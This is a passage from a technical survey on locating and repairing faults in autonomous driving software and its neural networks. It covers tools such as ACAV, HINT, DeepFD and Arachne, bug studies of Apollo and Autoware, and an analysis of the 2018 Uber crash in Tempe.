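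IRCA can also rule out perception as the cause of a failure. In one simulated drive, Autoware would not drive up a ramp because it treated the slope as an obstacle. IRCA showed that object recognition was not the cause. Further investigation found that the planner was also reading raw lidar points, from which perception had not yet removed the road surface, so repairing a neural network would not have helped. Autoware's developers confirmed the problem.

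The researchers also drove a real car around a small residential area and found two failures, one involving a pedestrian 13 metres ahead, close to a parked car, and the other a traffic cone 10 metres ahead. A person at the scene supplied the correct answer. IRCA traced the missed pedestrian to the step that groups lidar points, and the system detected the pedestrian when the researchers corrected that step's output. This shows that the method does not depend entirely on a simulator. But correcting a recorded perception output is easier than replaying a crash, where every corrected output would change what the car did next.

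### Analysing the recording alone

*ACAV* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2024) starts with a recording of the messages between Apollo's modules and does not rerun the accident, so chance differences between runs do not affect it. It cuts the recording into frames of 0.08 seconds and discards stretches unrelated to the accident, such as driving on an empty road. This shortened the recordings by 62% on average, and in one example from 17 seconds to four. It then uses rules from California's traffic laws and driver's handbook to mark the dangerous frames.

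ACAV looks for causes in those frames using a station-time graph, which plots how far along its path the car will be at each moment. Another vehicle appears as a block. Suppose that vehicle will occupy the path from 10 to 15 metres ahead between 2 and 4 seconds from now. A car that holds 8 metres per second has reached 16 metres after 2 seconds, so it passes first. At 2 metres per second, it has covered only 8 metres after 4 seconds, so the other vehicle has left before it arrives. At 5 metres per second, its line runs into the block and the vehicles collide.

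In one recorded accident, Apollo overtook a vehicle at a junction because it had failed to predict another vehicle's path. By the time it predicted that path correctly, it was travelling at 39 km/h and was less than 14 metres away. It correctly decided to yield, but too late to avoid the accident. ACAV reported the wrong prediction, the decision to overtake, an unsuitable planned speed and some skidding.

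Lists like this are typical. ACAV found at least one cause in 103 of 110 accident recordings and reported 264 causes in total, including 51 wrongly predicted paths, 67 unsafe plans for the car's movement, and 103 cases of the car failing to follow its plan. If each of the 103 explained recordings contains one failure to follow the plan, that failure does little to distinguish one accident from another.

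Sun and colleagues also analysed 1,206 accidents from versions of Apollo with deliberately inserted faults. ACAV correctly identified causes in 96% of the accidents due to prediction errors and 86% of those due to planning errors. But it never tests whether the accident would have happened without a suspected cause, so an engineer would still need a replay to decide which of the listed causes mattered. *ADSDx* (2025), a newer accident-diagnosis framework from researchers at Fudan and ShanghaiTech universities, includes its own simulation platform.

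ACAV could in principle analyse a real crash that nobody can reconstruct, but its five categories of cause do not include perception errors. Someone would have to label the camera images before any tool could check whether perception was wrong.

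## Faults in the ordinary code around the network

A driving system that uses neural networks still contains hundreds of thousands of lines of handwritten code, and many failures come from mistakes in that code. An engineer can trace these failures to the faulty code and fix it, as in any other software.

### Where developers fix bugs

Garcia, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *A Comprehensive Study of Autonomous Vehicle Bugs*, examined 499 bugs that the developers of Apollo and Autoware had fixed by mid-2019. They searched the projects' accepted pull requests (proposed changes to the code) for words such as "fix" and "defect". Two researchers then read each one to decide what had gone wrong and where. The last column of the table counts bugs that affected how the car drove, such as its speed, lane position or response to traffic lights.

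| Component | Bugs | Affected driving |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 135 | 90 |
| Perception | 83 | 12 |
| Localisation (working out where the car is) | 57 | 13 |
| Map | 18 | 9 |
| Prediction | 8 | 7 |
| Control | 4 | 3 |
| Everything else, such as tools, drivers and documentation | 194 | 6 |

Planning accounts for almost two-thirds of the bugs that affected driving. One Apollo example involves a condition that checks whether the car is below the speed limit for a U-turn, the kind of code that program analysis handles well.

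Incorrectly implemented algorithms caused the most bugs, 139. Incorrect configuration caused 136, but more than half of those only prevented the software from building. Another 126 came from wrong assignments, wrong or missing conditions, and wrong calculations. These usually took 20 lines or fewer to fix, so Garcia and colleagues consider them good candidates for existing tools that locate and repair faults. Algorithm bugs took 104 lines on average to fix and have no single faulty line either, but a programmer can at least read the code and reason about it.

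In *A Comprehensive Study of Bug-Fix Patterns in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Chen, Huai and colleagues (2025) repeated the exercise with 1,331 fixes dated up to November 2023, three-quarters of them in Autoware. When they grouped fixes by the algorithm involved, 286 concerned planning and navigation, 39 perception and sensing, and 15 prediction. They included only pull requests that changed a single file, so larger repairs are missing.

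One example is a bug in code that handles traffic-light signals from two sources, the car's own perception and an external one. When the latest perception message was too old, the program discarded the external signals instead of the outdated ones from perception. Even if the perception network had read every light correctly, the car might still have acted on a light that had since changed. The repair replaced one variable name with another.

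### What the counts leave out

These studies provide little evidence of how often the networks themselves cause failures. Garcia and colleagues sorted bugs into 13 causes, none of which is a badly trained network. Both studies count accepted changes to a code repository. If a network mistakes a truck for a traffic light, its developers will probably collect more images and retrain it. They may then add the new weights to the repository without mentioning a bug, or not add them at all.

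The figures for object detection suggest that this gap is large. Of the 55 object-detection bugs that Garcia and colleagues found, 28 crashed the program or prevented it from building, and only eight affected driving. The object detectors in two driving systems probably caused more than eight driving problems in several years.

Researchers can count neural-network faults if they look for them. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) summarises a study by Tang and colleagues of 235 bugs in OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. Tang's team gave network faults their own category and searched online discussions as well as the code repository. Bugs in the interface with different car models made up 31% of the total, and planning and control bugs made up 26%. Network, hardware and display bugs together made up the remaining 43%.

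The counts also reflect where developers spend their time. Chen and colleagues note that Autoware's planning module is especially large and receives many outside contributions, which may explain why so many fixes are there. A fix also does not imply an accident, and only five of the 499 bugs in the earlier study had reports that explicitly mentioned a safety or security problem.

Garcia and colleagues suggest that researchers should perhaps focus more on planning than on perception. Their data support studying planning more, but they don't justify neglecting perception, because their method would overlook the most errors there. The studies do establish that driving systems contain many bugs in readable code, apart from any faults in the networks.

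### The Uber crash in Tempe

An error in perception can also become dangerous because of how handwritten code responds to it. On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's recorded data. According to its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car was travelling at about 71 km/h when it first detected her.

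| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between not moving and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Not moving, partly in the car's lane |
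| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly ahead |

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the system planned to steer around the woman to the right. By 1.2 seconds, that was no longer possible, and the system detected an emergency. It then withheld braking for one second. With 0.2 seconds left, it sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown. The human operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit her at 63 km/h.

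A few written rules produced the changing predictions. The system predicted an object's path from its label and its earlier positions. The label gave the object a goal, so the system normally predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would follow that lane. An object labelled "other" had no goal, and the system assumed it would stay where it was. Whenever an object's label changed, the system ignored all of the object's earlier positions.

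Suppose an object is 6 metres to the left of the car's path, and a second later it is 4.6 metres from the path. It is moving towards the path at 1.4 metres per second and will reach it in a little over three seconds. This calculation needs no label. But if the label changes between the two measurements, the system treats the second position as the first one it has for that object. It then has no speed for the object and predicts that it will stay still or follow the lane. In Tempe, this kept happening until the woman was directly in front of the car.

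### Which errors came from the classifier?

The system never labelled the woman a pedestrian, and its labels kept changing. These were perception errors, presumably made by a learned classifier, but the written design also contributed. The NTSB attributes the missing label to her not being at a crosswalk and says that "the system design did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". A correct label might not have been enough, since the system assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk either. To predict that she would cross, it would have had to keep the pedestrian label long enough to measure her speed.

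A written rule discarded her earlier positions. The rule would have done little harm if the labels had been stable, and removing it would have made their instability matter less. The crash therefore resembles the accidents in which two modules both contribute and correcting either one might be enough to prevent the accident.

The delay before braking was another written rule. Uber added it so that the car would not brake violently when the system detected an emergency that did not exist, as it sometimes did. A further rule let the car brake up to its limits, a deceleration of 7 m/s² and a rate of increase in deceleration of 5 m/s³, only if that would prevent the collision. If it would only reduce the force of the impact, the car slowed gradually instead.

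A rough calculation shows how much these rules mattered. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was 74 metres from the point of impact and moving at 20 metres per second. Within its braking limits, it could have stopped in about 42 metres, so it had room to stop if it had predicted her path correctly. At 1.2 seconds, it was about 22 metres away and could no longer stop. Braking at once within the same limits would have reduced the impact speed from 63 km/h to about 56. If the braking could have built up at 20 m/s³, the limit Uber adopted later, the impact speed would have been about 37 km/h. The failure to predict her path therefore mattered much more than the one-second delay, which made only a modest difference by itself.

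Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement with its system switched on. The system began braking 1.4 seconds before impact and avoided the collision in 17 cases, because slowing the car gave her time to move out of the way. In the other three, the impact speed fell below 16 km/h. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

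The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a supporting document from the same investigation, lists what Uber changed afterwards. The new software kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed, no longer delayed braking, and could brake hard even when a collision was unavoidable. Uber ran the recorded sensor data through the new software, which labelled the woman a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and would have started braking with more than 4 seconds left. This is a kind of counterfactual replay, but Uber changed the perception software, the rules and other parts of the system together, so the result cannot show which change mattered or whether keeping her earlier positions would have been enough.

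The operator was looking at her phone instead of the road, and the NTSB named this, rather than the classifier or the rules, as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor safety management among the contributing factors. Investigators trying to prevent such deaths have to consider people and companies as well as software, whereas fault localisation is used only to find what to change in the system.

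For that narrower purpose, ordinary debugging would have been useful. A programmer who started from the wrong prediction at 2.6 seconds could have traced it back to the rule that discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions, without knowing anything about the classifier's weights. But the rule did what its designers intended, so the programmer would have had to question the design as well as the code to recognise it as a fault.

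### From a failed drive to a function

Tracing a failure by hand is slow in a system as large as Apollo, whose prediction module alone has more than 29,000 lines of code. *Hierarchical Fault Localization for Autonomous Driving Systems* presents HINT, a tool that uses language models to automate the search. The module-level methods identify only a module or a parameter, but HINT continues into the source code and ranks the classes (groups of related functions and data) and functions most likely to contain the fault.

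A real Apollo bug illustrates the problem. The car stayed behind a nearly stationary vehicle it should have overtaken, because the prediction module predicted that the vehicle would move into the car's path. The fault was in `FilterLaneSequences`, a handwritten filter meant to stop Apollo from predicting that nearby vehicles would change lanes. The filter checked only how close the vehicle was, so it also removed predictions that the vehicle would stay in its lane. Later steps then picked a wrong path from the remaining predictions. The repair added a check that the predicted path was a lane change. The prediction module also uses machine learning, but retraining a network would not have corrected the filter.

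HINT starts with a recording of a failed drive and first looks for the responsible module:

1. It arranges the modules' messages in order of time and finds the moments when the car broke a rule. Each rule is a formula with a numerical margin. If the car must stay at least half a metre from other vehicles, for instance, the margin is the actual distance minus 0.5, and a negative value is a violation.
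2. It draws the traffic on a map, seen from above. A language model uses the drawing and the measurements to write a description of what happened.
3. Another language-model agent proposes explanations, such as a wrong prediction or an unsuitable plan, and picks the most promising one to test.
4. The agent runs a prepared check on the recording. The check considers whether the module's output made sense given its inputs, the map and what happened next.
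5. The agent decides whether the module caused the problem, passed on an earlier error, reacted to one, or did something irrelevant. It then drops or refines the explanation and continues until it has a specific answer.

The fifth step is there because a harmless early error can look like the cause. Like ACAV, HINT works from the recording alone, so it never tests whether correcting the module would have prevented the failure.

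HINT then uses the module's code, configuration files and the recording to pick out the tasks that probably ran during the failure. For each task, one agent reads only the design documents and describes what the task should do, while a second reads only the code and describes what the task does. Because the first agent doesn't see the code, it can't mistake a bug there for intended behaviour. Both agents use the same four headings: the task's goal, when it should act, the safety limits it must respect, and its assumptions about the surroundings.

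For the overtaking bug, the documents should imply that the filter removes only lane changes near the car, while the code removes every path near the car. HINT gives such a mismatch a value V between 0 and 1, with more weight for safety limits, and calculates how suspicious the task is:

suspicion = p + (V − p) × D × C

Here p is 1 divided by the number of tasks, D is how well the documents support the description of the intended behaviour, and C is the share of the relevant code that the second agent analysed. Suppose there are ten tasks, so p is 0.1, and one has a mismatch of 0.9. If D is 0.8 and C is 0.75, that task's suspicion is 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.58. If the documents are vague and D is only 0.2, the suspicion falls to 0.22. HINT discards tasks below 0.3, so poor documentation can hide a real bug. It divides the suspicion for each remaining task among the functions involved.

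### How well it works

The researchers tested HINT on 63 faults they had inserted into Apollo and on nine real bugs from its history. The inserted faults included reversed conditions, missing safety checks and wrong thresholds. They kept a case only if the current version of Apollo passed the test and the faulty version failed. They ran each case at least three times, and two developers checked in the logs that the faulty code had triggered the failure. That check matters because a failure that occurs in 30% of runs has about a one-in-three chance of not appearing in three runs.

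For comparison, Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, received the same recordings, documents and code. It was also tested with HINT's prepared checks. The table shows how many faults each approach located without being told which module was faulty.

| Faults located | Claude Code | Claude Code with the checks | HINT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted: right class in the top five | 18 of 63 | 35 of 63 | 42 of 63 |
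| Inserted: right function in the top ten | 16 of 63 | 40 of 63 | 51 of 63 |
| Real: right class in the top five | 5 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 7 of 9 |
| Real: right function in the top ten | 5 of 9 | 5 of 9 | 7 of 9 |

The paper's main result on real bugs is that HINT scored 77.8% (seven of nine) and Claude Code scored 55.6% (five of nine). If the two tools were equally good, Fisher's exact test gives about a 31% chance of a gap at least this large in HINT's favour. The inserted faults provide much stronger evidence that HINT does better, but they may be easier to recognise than real ones. The paper also gives two figures for how often HINT ranked the right class first on the real bugs, 44% (four bugs) and 22% (two bugs), apparently for the same set-up.

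Other details make it hard to predict how well HINT would work elsewhere. The real bugs came from public pull requests, so the language models may have seen the corrected code during training, which could have helped both tools. Both tools did most of their reasoning with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, and the gap between them may differ with newer models. HINT also assumes that one module is mainly responsible for a failure, and the tests covered only failures that appeared within five seconds of the faulty behaviour.

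Without the description of the traffic, HINT identified the right module for only three of the nine real bugs instead of eight. When an ordinary static call graph, which shows which functions can call which others, replaced the list of tasks that had probably run, HINT ranked the right class in its top five for only two bugs. Apollo often calls a task through a general interface that has many versions. The version that runs depends on the situation, so a static graph has to include them all. This is a serious obstacle for program analysis, and it would exist even in a driving system with no neural networks.

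A ranked list of suspicious code is also only a starting point for a repair. Shaw and colleagues cite Parnin and Orso, who found that such lists did not always help programmers fix bugs faster. The HINT tests measured where the fault appeared in the list, not how long a developer needed to repair it.

None of the 72 faults was in perception. The researchers say that including perception would require reproducible failures with reliable labels. HINT's method might work on the handwritten parts of a perception module, such as the size limit that made Autoware discard a large vehicle. It would work much less well on a network such as `brake_model`, whose code does not show how it treats a red truck. The agent that reads the code would have nothing useful to compare with the documents.

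## Finding and repairing faults inside the network

When a network such as `brake_model` misreads a red truck, an engineer still has to find something to change. Researchers have proposed four substitutes for the faulty line of code: a mistake in the program that trained the network, a group of neurons or weights, a gap in the training images, and a concept that the network learned wrongly. Under Zeller's test, each counts as a cause only if changing it makes the failure disappear. A repair should also preserve the network's correct outputs, which is harder than in most code because each weight contributes to many outputs.

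### Mistakes in the training program

People make ordinary mistakes when they write the program that trains a network. They may choose the wrong loss function (the measure of error that training is meant to reduce), stop training too early, or set the learning rate badly. The learning rate, r, determines how far each step moves the weights. Suppose a network has a single weight, w, and its error is w². The slope of the error is 2w, so each step changes the weight to w − 2rw. With r = 0.1, the weight shrinks by a fifth at each step and approaches zero, the best value. With r = 1.1, a weight of 1 becomes −1.2, then 1.44, and keeps growing in magnitude.

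The DeepLocalize tool (2021) looks for symptoms of such mistakes during training. It averages the numbers in each layer and raises an alarm if the average is infinite or undefined, is zero too often, or stops changing. It then reports the layer and the training step. A successor, DeepDiagnosis, checks for more symptoms and sometimes suggests a fix. UMLAUT combines similar monitoring with rules of good practice, while Neuralint checks the program against 23 rules without training the network.

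DeepFD learns the symptoms of faults from examples. Its developers inserted mistakes into working training programs, ran the faulty programs, and trained classifiers to recognise five kinds of mistake from records of the runs. *DeepFD* (2022) reports that the tool located the faults in 42% of cases, compared with 23% for the best earlier tool.

*An Empirical Study of Fault Localisation Techniques for Deep Learning* (Humbatova, Kim and colleagues, 2024), an independent comparison, reports that only 9 of the 58 real faults in DeepFD's benchmark were reliably reproducible. For the other 49, the code did not match the original bug report, the fault did not show up, or the published fix did not help. The comparison left out DeepLocalize because that tool's messages do not identify a specific mistake.

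Humbatova and colleagues also found that a training fault often has many possible repairs. They changed one setting at a time, trained each variant ten times, and kept those that did at least as well as the known repair. The nine real faults had an average of 28 alternative repairs each. One program's 13 alternatives differed from the known repair in an average of nine or ten of its 12 settings. These faults have no single faulty setting comparable to line 8 of `middle`, so a tool may still be right when it names a different setting from the one the programmer changed.

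*Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2025) added GPT-4, a language model from 2023, to the comparison. The table shows the average share of each program's faults that each tool found in the nine real cases.

| Tool | Counting only the known repair | Counting equally good repairs |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFD | 30% | 50% |
| Neuralint | 8% | 22% |
| UMLAUT | 7% | 11% |
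| DeepDiagnosis | 4% | 9% |
| GPT-4 | 62% | 79% |

GPT-4 did best, although it read only the code and a short description of the task. But it usually listed six or seven possible problems, and fewer than half of the faults it named matched the known repair. The nine cases came from public Stack Overflow posts, so GPT-4 may have seen the answers during training. They also came from DeepFD's own benchmark, which gave DeepFD an advantage over the other specialised tools.

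*Fault Localization in Deep Learning-based Software* (2024) extends the search for faults to the whole development process, including the data. Its tool, FL4Deep, outperformed four other tools, including DeepFD, on 83 of 100 faulty programs.

Automatic repair of training programs worked less well than one might expect from these scores. Kim and colleagues found that choosing settings at random often worked better than AutoTrainer, a specialised repair tool.

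These tools look for mistakes that make a network bad at its task overall, but a correct training program can still produce a network that misreads one red truck. The benchmark included a network that steers a car in a simulator, but the comparison of fault-finding tools left it out because DeepDiagnosis could not handle it. A single repair experiment on that network would have taken more than 48 hours. Computing time would be a greater problem for a full-size perception network, since DeepFD trains the network 20 times for one diagnosis. An engineer can test a suspected setting by correcting it and retraining, but retraining may introduce new mistakes.

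### Scoring neurons

*DeepFault* (Eniser, Gerasimou and Sen, 2019) scores individual neurons with the formulas used to score lines of code. It counts how often each neuron is active when the network is right and when it is wrong. As in neuron coverage, a neuron is active if its output is above a chosen threshold. The scores can differ between neurons because different images activate different neurons.

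Suppose a network gets 20 of 1,000 test images wrong. Ochiai and Tarantula would score three of its neurons as follows:

| Neuron | Active on wrong images | Active on right images | Ochiai | Tarantula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 of 20 | 90 of 980 | 18/√(20 × 108) = 0.39 | 0.90/(0.90 + 0.09) = 0.91 |
| B | 20 of 20 | 980 of 980 | 20/√(20 × 1,000) = 0.14 | 1/(1 + 1) = 0.50 |
| C | 2 of 20 | 0 of 980 | 2/√(20 × 2) = 0.32 | 0.10/(0.10 + 0) = 1.00 |

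Ochiai ranks A first because A is active in most of the failures. Tarantula ranks C first because C is never active when the network is right, even though C could have contributed to only two failures. *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) reports similar disagreements. Ochiai and a third formula, Barinel, often picked the same neurons, while Tarantula picked different ones, particularly in convolutional networks. Researchers can compare the formulas on ordinary code by checking which one ranks a known bug highest, but a trained network usually has no known faulty neuron to check against.

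Eniser and colleagues altered correctly classified images so that they activated the suspicious neurons more strongly, and the network often misclassified the altered images. This is evidence that the neurons can cause errors, but weak evidence that they caused the original ones. For example, a neuron that responds to red circles would get a high score if most of the errors involved red trucks with round markings, even though the network may need that neuron to recognise real traffic lights. The tool does not test this by changing the neurons' weights.

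### Changing a few weights

Sohn, Kang and Yoo (2019), in *Search Based Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, go further and change the weights. Their tool, Arachne, starts with images that the network gets wrong and considers only the weights leading into the final layer. It measures two things for each weight:

- The gradient is how quickly the error on those images changes as the weight changes.
- The forward impact is the weight multiplied by the output of the neuron it comes from, which is what the weight contributes to the answer.

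Arachne first keeps the weights with the largest gradients, 20 for each misclassified image. It then drops any weight that has both a smaller gradient and a smaller impact than some other weight. For example, a weight with a gradient of 0.5 and an impact of 0.6 rules out one with 0.4 and 0.5, but not one with 0.9 and 0.2, because that one has a larger gradient. When Arachne was given five misclassified images, about five weights usually remained.

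To find new values for these weights, Arachne uses particle swarm optimisation. It creates 100 candidate sets of values and moves each one towards the best set it has found so far and the best that any candidate has found. It judges them by

fitness = (repaired + 1)/(L₁ + 1) + (kept + 1)/(L₂ + 1).

Here "repaired" is the number of images the network used to get wrong and now gets right, and "kept" is the number it still gets right out of 200 it got right before. L₁ and L₂ are the network's losses on these two groups, which let the search make progress even before an answer changes.

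Sohn and colleagues tested Arachne on three image classifiers whose training they had stopped early to leave plenty of errors to repair. In each attempt, they picked a misclassified image at random and tried to correct its classification without breaking any of the 200 correct ones. Arachne succeeded in 20% of 30 attempts on pictures of clothing, 63% on German traffic signs and 37% on CIFAR-10. When it changed randomly chosen weights in the final layer instead, it repaired nothing. The choice of weights therefore matters, even if none of them can be called the fault.

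Arachne did better when it worked on several examples of the same mistake. The most common mistake on CIFAR-10 was labeling cats as dogs. The repairs reduced this mistake by 27.5% on the training images and 21.3% on new ones, but the network then mislabeled more dogs. Overall accuracy on new images stayed at about 70%. Arachne had mainly moved the boundary between the two labels, much as ROCAS did when it raised LAV's braking threshold. Arachne's changes are more selective than raising a threshold, but like the threshold, they come after the layers that extract features from the image.

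Sohn and colleagues compared Arachne with retraining on the same few images. For the second most common CIFAR-10 mistake, retraining corrected 75% of the chosen images and Arachne 44%. But in 80% of its runs, Arachne corrected at least one image without causing an error on any of the 200 previously correct images, while retraining did so in only 20%. Retraining usually gave better overall accuracy, so the choice between them depends on whether the developer wants a more accurate network or a fix for a particular error.

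In *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model*, Nakagawa, Tokumoto and colleagues (2025) at Fujitsu tried to repair a network without breaking any of its correct answers. The network sorts pictures of cars into seven classes. They used a related tool that selects weights that strongly affect the wrong answers, leaving out those that also strongly affect the right ones. They tried 66 combinations of settings, ten times each. When they required every correct answer in both the training and test data to stay correct, the tool repaired one image or none. Some settings left the weights almost unchanged. Partly hidden cars were especially difficult, probably because a car can be hidden in so many ways.

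In one experiment, checking more correct images made the repair worse. The tool's score included six times the share of correct images that stayed correct. Breaking one of 500 such images lowered the score by 6/500 = 0.012 points, but breaking one of 1,000 lowered it by only 0.006, so the search was more likely to break them. An engineer could correct for this by increasing the penalty, but it shows how easily the scoring rule can undermine a repair.

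### Repairs with a proof

Provable repair replaces this trial and error with a calculation. In the small braking network from the discussion of decision boundaries, the output is A + B − C − 0.5, and the car brakes if it is above zero. When x = 1 and y = 1.4, A and C are zero and B is 0.4, so the output is −0.1 and the car does not brake. Suppose an engineer wants the car to brake here, with an output of at least 0.1. If b is the weight on B, the output is 0.4b − 0.5, so b has to rise from 1 to at least 1.5.

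An engineer can state many such requirements, including some that preserve answers the network already gets right. If only one layer changes and the pattern of active units stays fixed, each requirement is a linear condition on that layer's weights. A standard solver can then find the smallest change that satisfies them all or prove that no change to this layer can.

*Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) extends the method from single inputs to whole regions. If the same units stay on throughout a region, the output is a linear formula there, so meeting a requirement at every corner means meeting it everywhere inside. The method therefore only needs to repair the corners. For example, with b = 1.5 and x = 1, the output is 0.1 at y = 1.4 and 1 at y = 2. The same units stay on between those two points, so the output is at least 0.1 everywhere between them.

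The guarantee does not cover inputs that the engineer left out. Where B is the only active unit, the original network brakes if y is above 1.5 and the repaired one if y is above 1.33, so some cars would now brake in situations where the engineer had not requested it. *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (2021) limits such side effects by confining the change to the region around the faulty input. In an image network, though, that region may be tiny, and the next camera frame of the same truck could easily activate a different set of units and fall outside it.

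Region repair has the same difficulties with images that formal verification does, so it is more practical for a network with a few named inputs, such as one used for collision avoidance, than for a network that reads camera images.

### Gaps in the training images

An engineer can also ask what the failing images have in common and collect more like them. HUDD, short for "Heatmap-based Unsupervised Debugging of DNNs", automates part of this. As *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches* (2023) describes it, the tool works in three steps:

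1. It makes a heatmap for each image that the network gets wrong, showing how much each neuron contributed to the answer. To do this, it divides the output among the neurons in the previous layer in proportion to their contributions and repeats the process back through the network. It then groups images with similar heatmaps.
2. An engineer looks at each group, works out what the images share, and judges how often that situation will arise and how dangerous it is.
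3. HUDD searches a pool of unlabelled images for ones that resemble each group. People label them, and the engineer retrains the network.

Suppose two neurons contributed 0.8 and 0.1 to one wrong answer, 0.7 and 0.2 to another, and 0.1 and 0.9 to a third. If each pair is a heatmap plotted as a point on a graph, the first two are 0.14 apart and the third is about 1 from either, so HUDD would group the first two. In practice, HUDD compares heatmaps at every layer and uses the layer that gives the tightest groups. Comparing heatmaps has an advantage over comparing pixels because two photographs may look quite different and still mislead the network in the same way.

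*HUDD* (Fahmy, Pastore and Briand, 2022) reports that the tool identified all the distinct causes of error in several automotive networks, and that retraining on the images it chose improved accuracy more than existing selection methods did. That comparison matters because adding almost any new images might help a little. The original paper, *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning* (2020), more cautiously calls the shared characteristics "plausible causes".

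SEDE, a later tool from the same group, uses a simulator to describe what a set of failing images has in common. It generates simulated images that resemble them and derives rules from the simulator's settings, such as the angle of a person's head. Engineers can then generate as many new training images as they need, although simulated images may differ from real ones.

This approach suits networks better than searching for a faulty weight, because developers already improve networks by changing the data. It also gives the engineer a readable description, such as "trucks seen at an angle". But HUDD needs a varied collection of failures. One drive past LAV's red truck would supply about 20 nearly identical frames, which would form a single group whatever the reason for the error. The engineer would still have to find out whether other red trucks, or other vehicles at the same angle, caused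 the same error.

Retraining changes a network's mistakes even without new pictures, so if errors fall after an engineer adds 500 pictures of trucks, that does not prove the pictures were the reason. The retrained network could also be more accurate overall but make new errors on images that the old one got right.

### Concepts the network has learned

Engineers want to know what a network recognised when it gives a wrong answer. A heatmap over the pixels shows which part of the image influenced the output most. For the red truck, it might highlight the cab without showing whether the colour, shape or angle was responsible.

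A concept probe is a small classifier that uses the network's internal values to predict whether an image contains something a person has chosen, such as a red circle. If the probe does well, the information is present in the network, though the network may not use it. A sparse autoencoder learns a large collection of features without needing a list of concepts in advance, and describes a layer's values as a sum of just a few of those features. People then try to name each feature by looking at the images that activate it.

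With either method, an engineer can test whether a concept affects the network's output by changing it inside the network. Suppose a feature seems to represent "round red light" and is active for the truck. If switching it off reduces `brake_model`'s output from 0.2 to nearly zero, the feature contributed to the error. But switching it off permanently may not be an acceptable repair, because it might also stop the car from recognising real red lights.

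Early tests showed that people can easily overestimate such explanations. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) planted known bugs in image classifiers. Heatmaps could reveal that a network relied on a picture's background, but they did not reliably expose mislabelled training images. People judging whether a network was defective relied mostly on its answers, not on the heatmaps.

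A second study by Adebayo and colleagues, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), tested heatmaps, concept-based explanations and rankings of influential training images. The methods were ineffective when the user did not know which misleading signal to look for, especially if the signal was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Engineers investigating an accident often do not know which signal to look for either. Heatmaps also sometimes made a network appear to rely on a signal it did not use.

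### Language models that read and edit weights

In 2026, researchers began asking general-purpose language models to read a network's weights and rewrite them directly, a method they call weight-space programming. The best evidence that it can repair a network comes from radiotherapy. In *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2026) trained small networks, each with 433 parameters, to decide whether a treatment request needed a specialist's attention. Four written rules determined the correct decision.

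The researchers planted flaws in the networks through the training data. In some networks, one rule applied during training only when another rule also did, so the network never learned to respond to the first rule alone. Similarly, a network can learn to associate red with traffic lights because its training images contain few other red objects. Claude Opus 5.5 received only the rules and the raw numbers, had no test data, and could not run code. It identified the broken rule in 16 of 18 flawed networks and repaired all 16.

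The 16 repairs were very small, and half of them changed three numbers or fewer. Fourteen broke none of the correct decisions among about 420,000 test requests, and the other two broke 2 and 18. Conventional retraining on 200,000 labelled requests repaired all 18 networks. It also broke few decisions, typically three with the better of two training schedules, but it changed nearly every number. An engineer therefore cannot review the changes one by one, as they could with a three-number repair.

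This result has limited implications for perception. Simple statistics, chosen for each type of flaw, found the same flaws without a language model. Testing the networks against the written rules detected every flaw in less than a second. No such rules exist for recognising a traffic light, and a camera image has no equivalent of the eight named inputs these networks used. When it was not forced to answer, Opus also cleared only two of five sound networks, and one forced "repair" broke 2,018 correct decisions.

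Some repairs that worked in testing failed in a faster, less precise 16-bit number format because they had introduced weights of 100,000 or more, which exceeded its range. In most of these cases, the network then sent every request to automated planning, including those that needed a specialist. Perception systems may use similar formats to save time, so engineers should test a repaired network on the hardware that will run it.

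*WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) tested language models on 42 tasks of this kind, with networks of 2,000 to 7 billion weights. Its scoring penalises damage to the network's other abilities, so a 10% drop elsewhere reduces the score by 20%. On the repair tasks, Opus 5.5 scored 0.40 out of 1, and GPT-6.1-sol scored 0.57 on the nine of 13 that it attempted. When the network under repair was itself a language model, no repair came close to one made by ordinary training methods.

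In another group of tasks, the tested models had to decide whether a network had a skill that something was blocking or had never learned it. This matters for debugging because editing a few weights may restore a blocked skill, but a missing one requires more training. The Claude models scored about 0.5, roughly chance. An engineer who asked one of them whether `brake_model` could already tell trucks from traffic lights might therefore get an unreliable answer.

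*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) casts doubt on whether the language models understand the networks they edit. It tests one model on raw weights with almost no clues about the task and describes the model's reading of them as "local arithmetic plus priors". A model that can run the network repeatedly may find a successful edit by trial and error. That edit is still a repair, but its success would not show that the model's explanation of the fault was correct.

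### From fixed images to a moving car

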